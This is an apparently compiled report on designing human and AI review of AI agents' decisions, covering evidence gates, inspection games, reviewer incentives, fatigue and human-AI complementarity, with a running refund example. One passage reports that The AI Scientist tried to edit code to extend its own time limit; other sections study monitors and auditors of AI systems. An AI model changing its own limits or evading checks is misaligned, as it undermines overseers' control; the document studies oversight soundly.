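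In their main model, the agent examines *n* options drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is worth some amount to the principal and a possibly unrelated amount to the agent. If the principal rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The agent therefore proposes its own favourite among the options that meet the principal's standard. With the right standard, the principal's expected value is at least half of what it would be if she saw all *n* options and chose the best one for herself. This holds however badly the agent's preferences conflict with hers.

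A suitable standard is the value that the best option has an even chance of reaching. Half the time, at least one option qualifies and the principal gets at least the standard. She also gets any excess above it whenever only one option qualifies, because the agent then has nothing else to propose. For each option, there is at least an even chance that no other qualifies. Adding the two amounts together gives at least half the expected value of the best option. (If several options can have exactly the same value, she may have to choose carefully between accepting "at least" and "more than" the standard.)

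Kleinberg and Kleinberg derive this result from prophet inequalities, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. The gambler can secure half of what a prophet who foresaw every prize would win. When an agent puts forward the option it likes most, its preferences correspond to the order in which the prizes arrive, and the result holds for any order.

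Suppose the agent finds three remedies, each equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to £10 to the retailer, and always prefers the one worth least. A retailer that accepts anything gets £2.50 on average, while one that could see all three remedies would get £7.50. Under the standard described above, the retailer accepts only remedies worth at least £7.94, which raises its average to £4.44 even though it gets nothing half the time. A standard of £6 would raise the average to £6.02. The rule guarantees the principal at least half of what it would get on average by seeing every option, but a principal who knows more about the options can often do better.

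The principal needs to know how many options the agent examined, but not what a proposal is worth to the agent. An agent that examined one option and claimed to have examined twenty would face an unrealistically high standard. The guarantee rises to 63% if the values to the two parties are independent and vary continuously. If the principal can also see what the proposal is worth to the agent, she can set a higher standard for proposals that suit the agent unusually well, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows.

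In a variant, the agent pays to find out whether each option is feasible. A rule that accounts for those costs and the chances of success still achieves half the net value of the best search.

The reviewer must be able to tell what a proposal is worth. Hajiaghayi and Shin summarise later work in which she cannot, and must set a rule beforehand for which options to allow, using only general knowledge about them. No such rule guarantees her any fixed share of the value she would get with full information. They also describe work in which several agents compete and only the one whose proposal she chooses gains anything. Under some conditions, her share of the full-information value approaches 100% as the number of agents grows.

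### An experiment with an evidence gate

The theory above assumes that a reviewer who steps in is competent, but an evidence gate is more useful when she may not be. In *Who May Overrule the Agent*, Ali (2026) compared a gate with a broad power to override, using language models as reviewers.

Each task offered seven options. The first duty was to choose one that satisfied a binding constraint, and the second was to choose the best overall of those that did. In one set of 96 tasks, the options were policies for seven simulated people with different preferences, and the constraint protected one person from a policy too far from what that person wanted. In another 96, the options were portfolios of public projects, which had to stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group.

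The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each saw every task three times, once with a correct first decision, once with one that broke the constraint, and once with one that was permitted but not the best. Each time, it recommended an option and filled in a record of the relevant figures. Under broad override, the recommendation took effect whenever the response was in the right format. Under the gate, it took effect only if the record correctly showed that the first decision broke the constraint and that the replacement did not. Ali applied both rules to the same responses, so any difference in the results came from the rule.

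When the first decision breached the constraint, the gate found the best option as often as broad override did, except on the portfolio tasks, where it blocked two successful corrections by Qwen. The table shows the results for the other first decisions. Its last column is calculated for decisions that satisfy the constraint.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct decisions spoiled by broad override, out of 96 | Permitted decisions improved to the best by broad override, out of 96 | Gate does better if the share of correct decisions is above |
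|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Portfolios | Qwen | 57 | 49 | 46.2% |
| Portfolios | Mistral | 39 | 84 | 68.3% |

The gate prevented all of these wrongful overrides and all of these improvements. As Ali points out, this is true by definition, because the gate never allows a change to a decision that satisfies the constraint. The experiment measured the size of each effect, which varied greatly between tasks. An agent that is right 90% of the time would be above all four thresholds, so a retailer with such an agent, and with reviewers about as unreliable as those in the experiment, should prefer the gate. If the agent usually makes permissible but mediocre decisions, a reviewer with broad powers could be worth more.

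The figures measure only whether the final decision was the best option. A replacement that was much better than the original but still second best counts as no improvement, and a trivial wrongful override counts the same as a disastrous one. The retailer's loss depends on the size of its errors, so these thresholds would not apply to it directly even if its reviewers behaved like the two models.

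The number of spoiled decisions also depended heavily on the task and on the reviewer's form. In an earlier version of the policy tasks, where only one option satisfied the constraint, broad override spoiled just eight of Qwen's 96 correct decisions and five of Mistral's. The form in the main experiment always asked for a recommendation, although the reviewer could recommend the original decision. Ali therefore reran 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate the decision.

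Qwen now retained all 48 correct decisions, but it also retained all 48 mediocre ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced every correct decision, and three of its replacements broke the constraint. It changed 30 of the 48 mediocre decisions to the best option and five to options that broke the constraint. Neither model escalated any decision. Telling a reviewer that it may leave a decision alone does not replace a rule about when its changes take effect, at least with these models.

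On the policy tasks, Ali also had each model make the first decision and a separate run of the same model review it. Few of the first decisions were correct, because the models tended to favour the protected person too strongly. With broad powers, Qwen corrected two decisions and spoiled seven, while with the gate it corrected one and spoiled none. Mistral corrected six and spoiled four with broad powers, but nothing changed with the gate, so a gate can be safe mainly because it allows very few changes.

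Human reviewers may behave differently from either model, so their mistakes would need separate study. The tasks were also unusually well suited to a gate, since software could check the constraint exactly. If the written constraint leaves out something important, a gate will reliably protect bad decisions that satisfy it. Ali suggests, but did not test, letting reviewers correct verifiable breaches on their own authority and sending other proposed improvements to a further vote, a human, or a more expensive process.

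### What the law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, though the Act's duties for those systems do not yet apply. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not specify when they should let a decision stand. A reviewer who practised fresh review and one who reversed only clear breaches could both comply, with very different results.

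Courts have much more developed rules for reviewing decisions by government agencies. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, a court applying this standard checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors, ignored an important part of the problem or made a clear error of judgement, and whether its choice has a rational connection to the facts. The court should not substitute its own judgement for the agency's. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally defer most to an agency's predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

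This resembles an evidence gate more than a tolerance, because the challenger has to identify a fault in the decision, not just propose a better one. It is looser than Ali's gate, because judges can disagree about what counts as a clear error. Courts can also send a decision back for the agency to reconsider, which avoids the risk of a less expert reviewer replacing it with a worse one. A retailer's reviewer could do the same by returning a claim to the agent with the missing fact.

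Deference can also depend on the kind of question. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the law. By analogy, a reviewer might decide for herself what the retailer's refund policy means but defer to the agent on how badly a kettle is damaged.

Courts usually justify deferring to an agency by pointing to its expertise and the reasons it gives, and both are harder to assess when the agency relies on an AI system. *Machine Rulemaking* suggests that an agency could often satisfy the standard of review by documenting how it designed, trained and tested a model. But a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. If a law requires the agency to consider three factors, the agency can show that it gave the model data on all three, but not that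 the model gave any weight to the third.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece, adds that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Courts have a similar problem with human officials and deal with it by checking the procedures they followed. The piece argues that this works less well for AI systems because safeguards such as oaths of office and whistleblower protections do not apply to them. It describes an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". A reviewer who checked only whether the state had followed its procedures might miss this mistake, which is obvious from the decision itself.

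Caputo proposes a standard called "deference to audit". A court would presume that the technical parts of an AI-assisted decision were reasonable if the government agency had tested the system's performance, tried to make it fail, monitored it, recorded changes to it and had someone independent verify that it met the audit standards. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by simply asserting that AI systems are untrustworthy.

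Under this proposal, deference depends on evidence about the whole system. This takes less work than examining every decision, because one audit can support thousands of them. In the refund example, the retailer would learn more about the agent's bias from an audit, which would help it choose a tolerance, but the reviewer would not learn whether the agent was right about a particular kettle. An audit can also become out of date. Caputo would require an agency to update its documentation, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change to the model significantly affected its outcomes, its reasoning or the people it applied to. An update could also make a tolerance ineffective. If it raised the refund agent's bias from 0.3 to 0.31, a tolerance of 0.09 would no longer restrain the agent, which would go back to overpaying by the full amount.

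## Whether the reviewer will keep to the rule

A tolerance of 0.09 restrains the refund agent only if the reviewer leaves errors of that size alone and keeps looking for larger ones. Once the agent behaves well, she has reasons to do neither. Correcting the small error in front of her would save money, and skipping claims that rarely need correcting would save time. (The refund figures in this section are illustrations worked out here, not published results.)

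### The temptation to correct a small error

A boss who can overturn any decision can't really give a subordinate the right to decide; she can only promise not to interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is normal in organisations, where decision rights are "loaned, not owned". Such a promise rests on a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because they want it to continue.

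In their model, the subordinate works to find projects, some of which are bad for the boss. If she rejects the bad ones, he has less reason to search, so she may do better in the long run by accepting whatever he proposes. The difficulty comes when she knows that the project in front of her is bad. Let *L* be what accepting it would cost her, *V* her average payoff per period while he trusts her, *W* her average payoff once he doesn't, and *r* the interest rate per period. In this notation, she keeps her promise if:

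*L* ≤ (*V* − *W*)/*r*

The right-hand side is the present value of keeping his trust, assuming that she loses it for good if she breaks her word once.

Suppose that 70% of projects are worth 10 to the boss and the rest cost her 4 (invented figures). A subordinate who trusts her finds a project in 80% of periods, and one who doesn't finds one in 50%. Her average payoff per period is 4.64 with the promise and 3.5 without it. At an interest rate of 10%, the difference of 1.14 per period is worth 11.4 today, so she accepts a project that costs her 4. At 30%, it is worth 3.8, so she rejects the project.

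For the retailer, correcting an overpayment of 0.09 saves 0.0081, or 32p. But if the agent then expects fresh review, it goes back to overpaying by 0.3, and the retailer loses an extra 0.0378, or £1.51, on every later claim. At 1,000 claims a day, these losses come so soon that interest hardly matters. The retailer should therefore keep its promise, provided the agent would notice if the retailer broke it.

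An agent that learns only from a quarterly update won't notice until the next update that the reviewer has broken the rule. She could correct every small error she found until then, saving 0.004 per claim on average. The extra loss in the next quarter would be more than nine times as large, so breaking the rule would still do more harm than good unless the retailer plans to replace the agent first. If both sides know the replacement date, the reviewer has no reason to keep her promise in the final quarter, and the agent has no reason to trust it. She then has no trust to protect in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

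The reviewer may also have a shorter horizon than the retailer. If her manager judges her on this month's refund bill, the 32p counts in her favour and the later losses appear in someone else's figures.

The reviewer's temptation to break her promise also depends on what she knows. Baker and colleagues compare two information structures and find that each creates a different temptation. A retailer that knows its agent always overpays by 0.09 can be tempted without reading a claim, since it could take 0.09 off every refund.

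### The temptation to stop looking

Game theorists have studied the second problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the work that followed. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which a citizen decides whether to commit a crime and an inspector decides whether to pay for an inspection. The inspector wants to inspect only if there is a crime, and the citizen wants to commit one only if nobody is inspecting.

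The refund case has the same structure. Suppose the retailer's owner reviews claims herself. Reading a claim costs £1 and always reveals the right refund, and she does not correct overpayments of 0.09. The table gives her cost per claim, including the £1 for reading it, and the agent's loss in the units used earlier.

| | Agent overpays by 0.09 | Agent overpays by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner reads the claim | Owner £1.32, agent 0.0441 | Owner £1.00, agent 0.09 |
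| Owner doesn't read it | Owner £0.32, agent 0.0441 | Owner £3.60, agent 0 |

If the reviewer reads every claim, the agent stays within the tolerance. She then pays £1 per claim to find errors she will leave in place, so she stops reading. The agent then overpays by 0.3, and each reading would save her £2.60, so she starts again.

In the only equilibrium, the reviewer and the agent both act unpredictably. She reads 49% of claims, a rate at which the agent does equally well with either of its two choices. The agent overpays by 0.3 on 28% of claims, so reading a claim costs her the same on average as not reading it. Her average cost is £1.23 a claim.

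| Arrangement | Share of claims read | Share overpaid by 0.3 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh review of about half the claims | 49% | 100% | £2.33 |
| Fresh review of every claim | 100% | 100% | £1.00 |
| Tolerance of 0.09, owner free to skip | 49% | 28% | £1.23 |
| Tolerance of 0.09, reading rate fixed | 49% | 0% | £0.81 |

Tolerance therefore loses much of its advantage when the owner can't commit to reading. Fresh review doesn't have this problem, because the agent overpays on every claim and each reading recovers more than it costs. An owner who has time to read everything but can't trust herself to keep reading should drop the tolerance, while one who can read only about half the claims should keep it.

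Each side's behaviour in this equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs, so penalising the agent reduces how often the reviewer inspects claims but not how often the agent overpays. If the agent loses an extra 0.03 whenever she overrules it, she needs to read only 37% of claims to keep it indifferent, but it still overpays by 0.3 on 28%. Halving the cost of a reading would halve the overpayments. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this "paradox of penalties" to earlier work on crime. It also reports that in laboratory experiments higher punishment does reduce inspection, but people respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore still be useful to the retailer, though they may tempt the reviewer to read fewer claims.

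### Ways to hold the reviewer to the rule

Software could block any correction of 0.09 or less. But if the reviewer supplies the figure for the right refund, she can avoid the block by misstating it. Suppose the agent pays 0.59 when the right refund is 0.5. The software would reject a correction to 0.5 but accept one to 0.49, which is nearly as good for the retailer. Enforcing a tolerance this way therefore requires evidence for her figure. An evidence gate doesn't depend on her figure, so it is easier to enforce.

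The retailer can also change its own software. A setting that needs two directors' approval is a stronger promise than one that the reviewer's manager can switch off, but the retailer keeps the right in both cases. Baker and colleagues consider divestiture, in which the boss delegates formally by selling the part of the business that makes the decision. The retailer could similarly hire an outside claims firm whose contract makes the firm's decisions final, but would then lose the power to override them.

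Software is less help with the temptation to stop looking, because it can make the reviewer open a claim but can't make her examine it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checking an agent's code were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

Deciding on audits in advance addresses that temptation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector chooses afresh at each stage, both sides randomise and some violations occur. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. The number of inspections is the same, but the inspector can no longer choose to skip one. For the retailer, fixing the reading rate at 49% cuts the cost from £1.23 to 81p a claim, though in practice the rate or the tolerance would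 need to be slightly higher. The best combination, reading 61% of claims with a tolerance of 0.065, costs 78p a claim.

The condition "as long as inspections remain" can fail if the retailer audits exactly 490 claims a day and the agent can count them, because the agent has no reason to hold back once the reviewer has finished. The retailer can avoid this by deciding at random, independently for each claim, whether to audit it. If the number of audits must be fixed, spreading them evenly may not be best. With one inspection over three periods and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, von Stengel's formula gives a 25% chance of inspection in each of the first two periods and 50% in the last. That model ends when the inspector catches a violation, so it fits a retailer that would withdraw the agent as soon as it caught one.

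The agent must also believe that the reviewer will keep to the schedule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that an audit deters misconduct if the inspector has visibly committed to it and the probability of detection times the penalty is at least the gain. If the audit is hidden or uncommitted, the agent responds to the rate it expects, which may be lower than the real one. A retailer that cannot commit to a rate could instead choose payments that make its announced rate credible. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies such contracts, in which the principal commits to payments but not to inspections, and proves that an optimal one always exists.

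Both parts of the promise can be easier to keep when the reviewer isn't the principal. An employee who doesn't bear the cost of a 0.09 overpayment has less reason to correct it, and the retailer can pay her to read claims that its owner would skip. Agarwal and colleagues cite work showing that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment when the principal can't commit to inspecting. According to the same work, collusion is a risk. Even if the reviewer and the refund agent don't conspire, both benefit from her approving everything if she wants a short queue and the agent gains from settlements that stand.

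Her pay therefore needs care. Paying her for each reversal gives her a reason to look, but also a reason to reverse decisions that were right or whose errors were within the tolerance. It can also make her prefer an agent that misbehaves. Suppose she gets £2 per reversal, each reading takes effort she values at £1, and she can choose and announce her own reading rate. If she reads 50% of claims, the agent stays within the tolerance, so she reverses nothing and loses 50p a claim. If she reads 48%, the agent overpays every time and she gains 48p a claim, so she will choose 48%.

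This helps to explain why stronger incentives to enforce the law make violations more frequent when the inspector moves first, as Andreozzi (2004) shows in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*. When both sides choose at the same time, a larger reward for catching violations makes them rarer, because the inspector is willing to look for them even when they are less common. The retailer can avoid the first case by setting the reading rate itself.

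Penalising wrongful overrides also has a drawback. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* finds that stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce mistakes but let crime rise, while weaker ones lower the quality of investigations, which also undermines deterrence. A reviewer who loses pay for every bad reversal may leave serious overpayments alone if she isn't certain about them.

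Paying for inspection avoids rewarding misconduct, but the retailer has to know that the reviewer did inspect. One way to check is to plant errors. Agarwal and colleagues describe a result by Rahman that occasional, deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring takes effort. If 2% of the claims in her queue are planted overpayments and she values the effort of reading a claim at £1, a bonus of £50 for each planted claim she finds just covers her effort, even if the agent never overpays by more than 0.09. The planted claims must look like real ones, and the retailer must stop them before any money is paid out.

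### When intervention motivates an agent

A promise not to interfere is worth making only if interference does harm. Most models of delegation assume that it does, because a boss who rejects a subordinate's proposal wastes the subordinate's work. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, show when interference helps. Their example is Steve Jobs, who asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box. The designers often found his involvement motivating, because he threw out their worst ideas and kept their best.

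In the model, the agent works to find an idea, then the principal works to discover what it is worth to each of them. Whoever holds the decision right accepts or rejects it. If nobody learns more, both would accept. The effect of the principal's involvement depends on a measure of alignment:

α = (total expected value to the agent of ideas the principal would reject) / (total expected value to the agent of ideas the agent would reject)

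If the principal keeps the decision, more investigation by her makes the agent work harder when α is positive and less hard when α is negative.

Suppose the retailer's agent looks for ways to satisfy angry customers. Of its ideas, 60% are worth 4 to both sides, 20% are worth −5 to both, and 20% are worth −5 to the retailer but 2 to the agent. A retailer that investigates will reject the last two groups. This spares the agent an expected loss of 1 and takes away an expected gain of 0.4, so α is 0.6 and intervention motivates the agent. If the ideas in the last group were worth 8 to the agent, α would be −0.6.

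Giving up the decision can also make the principal less helpful. In the example with α = 0.6, the retailer has half the incentive to investigate if the agent decides, because the agent would use the findings to reject only the ideas that both dislike. If the cost of investigation rises with the square of effort, the agent works harder when the retailer keeps the decision.

Active review suits an agent that shares the principal's aims and would be glad to have its mistakes corrected. The refund agent with a bias of 0.3, however, already knows the right refund. A review can only take away something it wants, so deference suits it better.

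Orzach and Quist also let the principal delegate informally by making it harder for herself to investigate, for instance by taking on other work. A manager who does this when alignment is low is "hands-off", while one who stays involved despite fairly low alignment is a "micromanager". Being too busy to look is an effective way to avoid correcting small errors, but it doesn't work for a tolerance, which requires the reviewer to look, see the error and leave it.

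### An agent with no career

These models describe people who remember how their bosses treated them and care about what happens next. A refund agent may have neither trait. If it keeps no memory between claims, it can't resent an earlier override or hope for more freedom later. The reviewer's conduct can still affect it through its instructions, past cases it can consult, or further training on reviewed decisions.

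When an agent is trained on past reviews, the reviewer's actual decisions matter more than the retailer's promises. If the records show her correcting overpayments of 0.09 as readily as those of 0.3, training on them gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller one. For Agarwal and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards. Motivation in Orzach and Quist's sense also has to be redefined for an AI agent. Its effort might be the number of records it checks before settling a claim, and review affects that number only if the agent's training or instructions connect the two.

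The principal's power to retrain also weakens the relational contract. An employee who has lost trust in his boss may stay uncooperative for years, but a retailer can restore last month's version of its agent. If it can do so immediately, it loses little by breaking the promise, and an agent that can anticipate this has no reason to rely on the promise. The opposite problem arises if the agent never changes after learning to overpay by only 0.09, because the reviewer can then correct every small error without provoking a response. The retailer gains from this until it trains a successor on the records.

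The inspection game applies better here, though its equilibrium may not. Agarwal and colleagues model one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it, both learning from rewards. Under ordinary conditions there is again no equilibrium in which either system always behaves the same way. The mixed equilibrium is generally unstable for systems that adjust gradually, so their behaviour may cycle around it. A retailer that reads fewer claims after every quiet month could start the same cycle. The swings might also be larger than with human staff, since one update can change the agent's behaviour on every claim at once.

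Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards. A controller chooses among eight reward schemes, some of which reward the auditor more for catching errors, and favours those that have recently produced better results for the principal. The researchers tested this on coding problems, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as both solver and auditor. The solver initially gave wrong code in 62% of its responses. This fell to 29% with changing rewards and stayed at about 60% with fixed ones. On a separate set of problems, the rate was 57% with changing rewards and 84% with a simple fixed reward, but with changing rewards the solver also declined to answer more often and got fewer problems right overall. Each method had only one training run, and a drop in the solver's errors doesn't prove that the auditor stayed vigilant.

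*The Oversight Game* (2025) models oversight more cooperatively. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, and both learn when oversight is needed. Review becomes a matter of coordination, so a quiet month need not be suspicious. The model suits an agent whose failures are unintentional. A refund agent whose objective favours overpaying by 0.3 has little reason to ask about the claims where asking would stop it, so the retailer would still need audits that don't depend on the agent choosing to ask.

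## What reviewers know and how they use the power to overrule

A reviewer can leave small errors alone, read as many claims as she promised to, and still overrule the agent wrongly. The running example has so far ruled this out by assuming that whenever she finds an answer, it is the right one. (The refund figures in this section are illustrations worked out here, not published results.)

### When the power to override does harm

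Suppose the reviewer's estimate of the right refund is correct on average but has an error with variance *v*. She still reaches a view on a share *q* of claims and, under fresh review, pays whatever she estimates. On those claims the retailer now loses *v* instead of nothing, so its average loss is:

(1 − *q*)*b*² + *qv*

Suppose the agent has a bias of 0.1 and the reviewer reaches a view on 49% of claims. If *v* is 0.04, the reviewer's typical error is 0.2, or 20% of the price, and the retailer's loss is 0.0247. With no reviewer, the loss would be 0.01, so the power to override costs the retailer 0.0147, or about 59p, per claim.

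Fresh review helps only if *v* is less than *b*², meaning the reviewer's typical error is smaller than the agent's bias. Otherwise, reaching a view more often doesn't help. If she had a view on every claim, the loss would rise to 0.04.

| Bias *b* | Loss with no review | Loss with an accurate reviewer | Loss if her typical error is 0.2 | With the less accurate reviewer, authorise if *k* is below |
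|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0051 | 0.0247 | 0.0586 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0204 | 0.0400 | 0.0433 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0459 | 0.0655 | 0.0178 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0816 | 0.1012 | never |

A reviewer who is useful with one agent can be harmful with another, even if she works in the same way. If the retailer replaces an agent whose bias is 0.3 with one whose bias is 0.1, her overrides go from saving 0.0245 per claim to costing 0.0147 per claim.

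Tolerance only partly solves this problem, because the reviewer disagrees most strongly with the agent when her own error is large. Suppose her estimate of the right refund is 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low the other half, and she accepts any refund within 0.12 of her estimate. The agent overpays by 0.1. When her estimate is too high, the agent's refund is only 0.1 away from it, so she lets the refund stand. When her estimate is too low, the gap is 0.3, so she overrules the agent and replaces an error of 0.1 with one of 0.2. The loss is about 0.017, lower than under fresh review but higher than with no reviewer.

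### Effort and fatigue

Reaching a good estimate takes effort, and a reviewer may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI system's answer and can either accept it or work out her own. Let *A* be the AI's chance of being right, *H* her own chance if she works it out, *c* the cost of her effort, and *S* what she gains from being right instead of wrong. She does best to accept the AI's answer when:

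*A* ≥ *H* − *c*/*S*

For example, suppose the agent settles 70% of claims correctly and the reviewer would settle 80% correctly. If working out a claim takes effort she values at 30p, and a correct result is worth £2 to her, she should accept any decision with at least a 65% chance of being right. She therefore lets the agent's decisions stand, even though she knows she would get more of them right. Unlike the reviewer in the inspection game, who stops looking because the agent is behaving well, she has a reason not to look even when it is behaving badly.

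Holstein and colleagues call skipping this check overreliance. As with other skipped checks, though, it harms the principal only if the principal has more at stake than the reviewer. If a correct result is worth £2 to each of them, checking takes 30p of effort and gains only 20p.

Their remedy is a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. A bonus of *c*/*H*, or 37.5p in this example, makes her accept the agent's decision only when the agent is at least as likely as she is to be right. They tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose from 16 categories themselves.

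The first group earned 6p per correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had chosen to work it out. The third also earned 3p, plus 6p for working out an image on which the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
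| Accuracy on images where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to work it out, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how people worked, since the fall in acceptance is far too large to be chance with 60 people in each group. The changes in accuracy are less convincing. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The third group also worked more slowly. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person in that group, compared with 16 in the group with no bonus.

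Paying for independent work also gives people a reason to fake it. Some participants who chose to work out an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer had probably just agreed with it, but others said they did so to collect the bonus. A retailer that paid its reviewer for working out refunds herself could end up paying more, and waiting a little longer, for figures she had copied from the agent.

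Even a willing reviewer gets tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a coding agent and an automated guard that scores each of the agent's actions for risk. The guard lets an action through if its score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a human for approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, each further review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

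| Reviews before she starts to tire | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard sends the reviewer more actions, fewer dangerous ones go through without review, but she tires and approves more of the dangerous ones she sees. Every harmless action she checks uses attention she may need for a dangerous one later. Past a certain point, the harm from her fatigue outweighs the benefit of checking more actions, so more human review makes the system less safe.

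This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The percentages of dangerous actions that get through also can't be applied to real systems, because Turan deliberately chose 125 mostly difficult actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The retailer's earlier calculations assume that the 490th reading of the day is as good as the first. If it isn't, two reviewers who read 245 claims each would catch more than one who reads them all, in the same total reading time.

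### Recognising the agent's mistakes

Extra effort is wasted if the reviewer can't recognise the agent's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether people and an AI system could do better together than either alone. Their questions covered general knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and detecting deception. On a test set of 952 questions, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority answer from small groups of people was correct on 49.9%.

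The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Given the two overall scores, the people must have been wrong and the model right on about 28%. If a reviewer as accurate as these groups had used fresh review on every question, she would have replaced about three correct answers with wrong ones for each error she corrected.

Combining the two sets of answers therefore depends on knowing when to prefer the human's answer. Xu and colleagues tried several rules based on how confident the person and the model were. The best rule raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%, but the study was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

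Showing people the model's reasoning helped them mostly by giving them correct answers to adopt. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people were right 28.4% of the time on their own. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time. The model alone scored 37.7%.

With this help, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the first group, although the second group contained more questions. People tended to favour the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

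The people in this experiment were not experts, and stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5-mini, so a claims specialist with a current agent could do better or worse. More generally, a reviewer needs to see the right question. In another part of the study, the model divided each problem into subtasks and passed the ones it was least sure of to people. This produced no correct answers on the deception problems. The model's subtasks covered the topics of the conversations, such as gardening, but not whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, if a refund agent asked its reviewer only about the condition of the kettle, she might not notice that the same customer had claimed for six kettles.

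Passi and Singh (2026) say in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a human overseer's power to intervene is useful only if she understands what the agent can and can't do, sees enough of what it does, has real control over its behaviour, and can act in time. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When experiments ran past their time limit during testing, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the results would not have known about this attempt.

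Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Even a reviewer whose accuracy doesn't slip can do more harm than good when the agent is very reliable. Suppose she judges 90% of yes-or-no claims correctly, her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, and she overrules it whenever she disagrees. If the agent is right 80% of the time, she corrects 18% of all its decisions and wrongly overrules 8%. If it is right 99% of the time, she corrects 0.9% and wrongly overrules 9.9%, or 11 wrongful overrides for each useful one.

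Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Turan had a language model classify the 125 coding actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was only moderate. Real reviewers can also differ in how much risk they accept. A reviewer whose attitude to risk differs from the principal's makes decisions the principal considers mistakes, even if she understands every case.

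### What the reviewer wants

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites field studies of hiring (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018), radiology (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) and pretrial courts (Angelova and colleagues, 2025). All three suggest that professionals follow algorithmic recommendations less than they should. The usual explanations are that professionals are overconfident and that they make mistakes when combining the algorithm's information with their own.

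The field studies are compatible with the evidence that people accept AI answers too readily, because the same people can also reject the AI when it would do better. In the image experiment, participants with no bonus accepted the AI's answer on 22% of the images where people do better, and declined to use it on 27% of the images where the AI does better. A principal therefore can't fix a reviewer's mistakes just by telling her to trust the agent more, or to trust it less.

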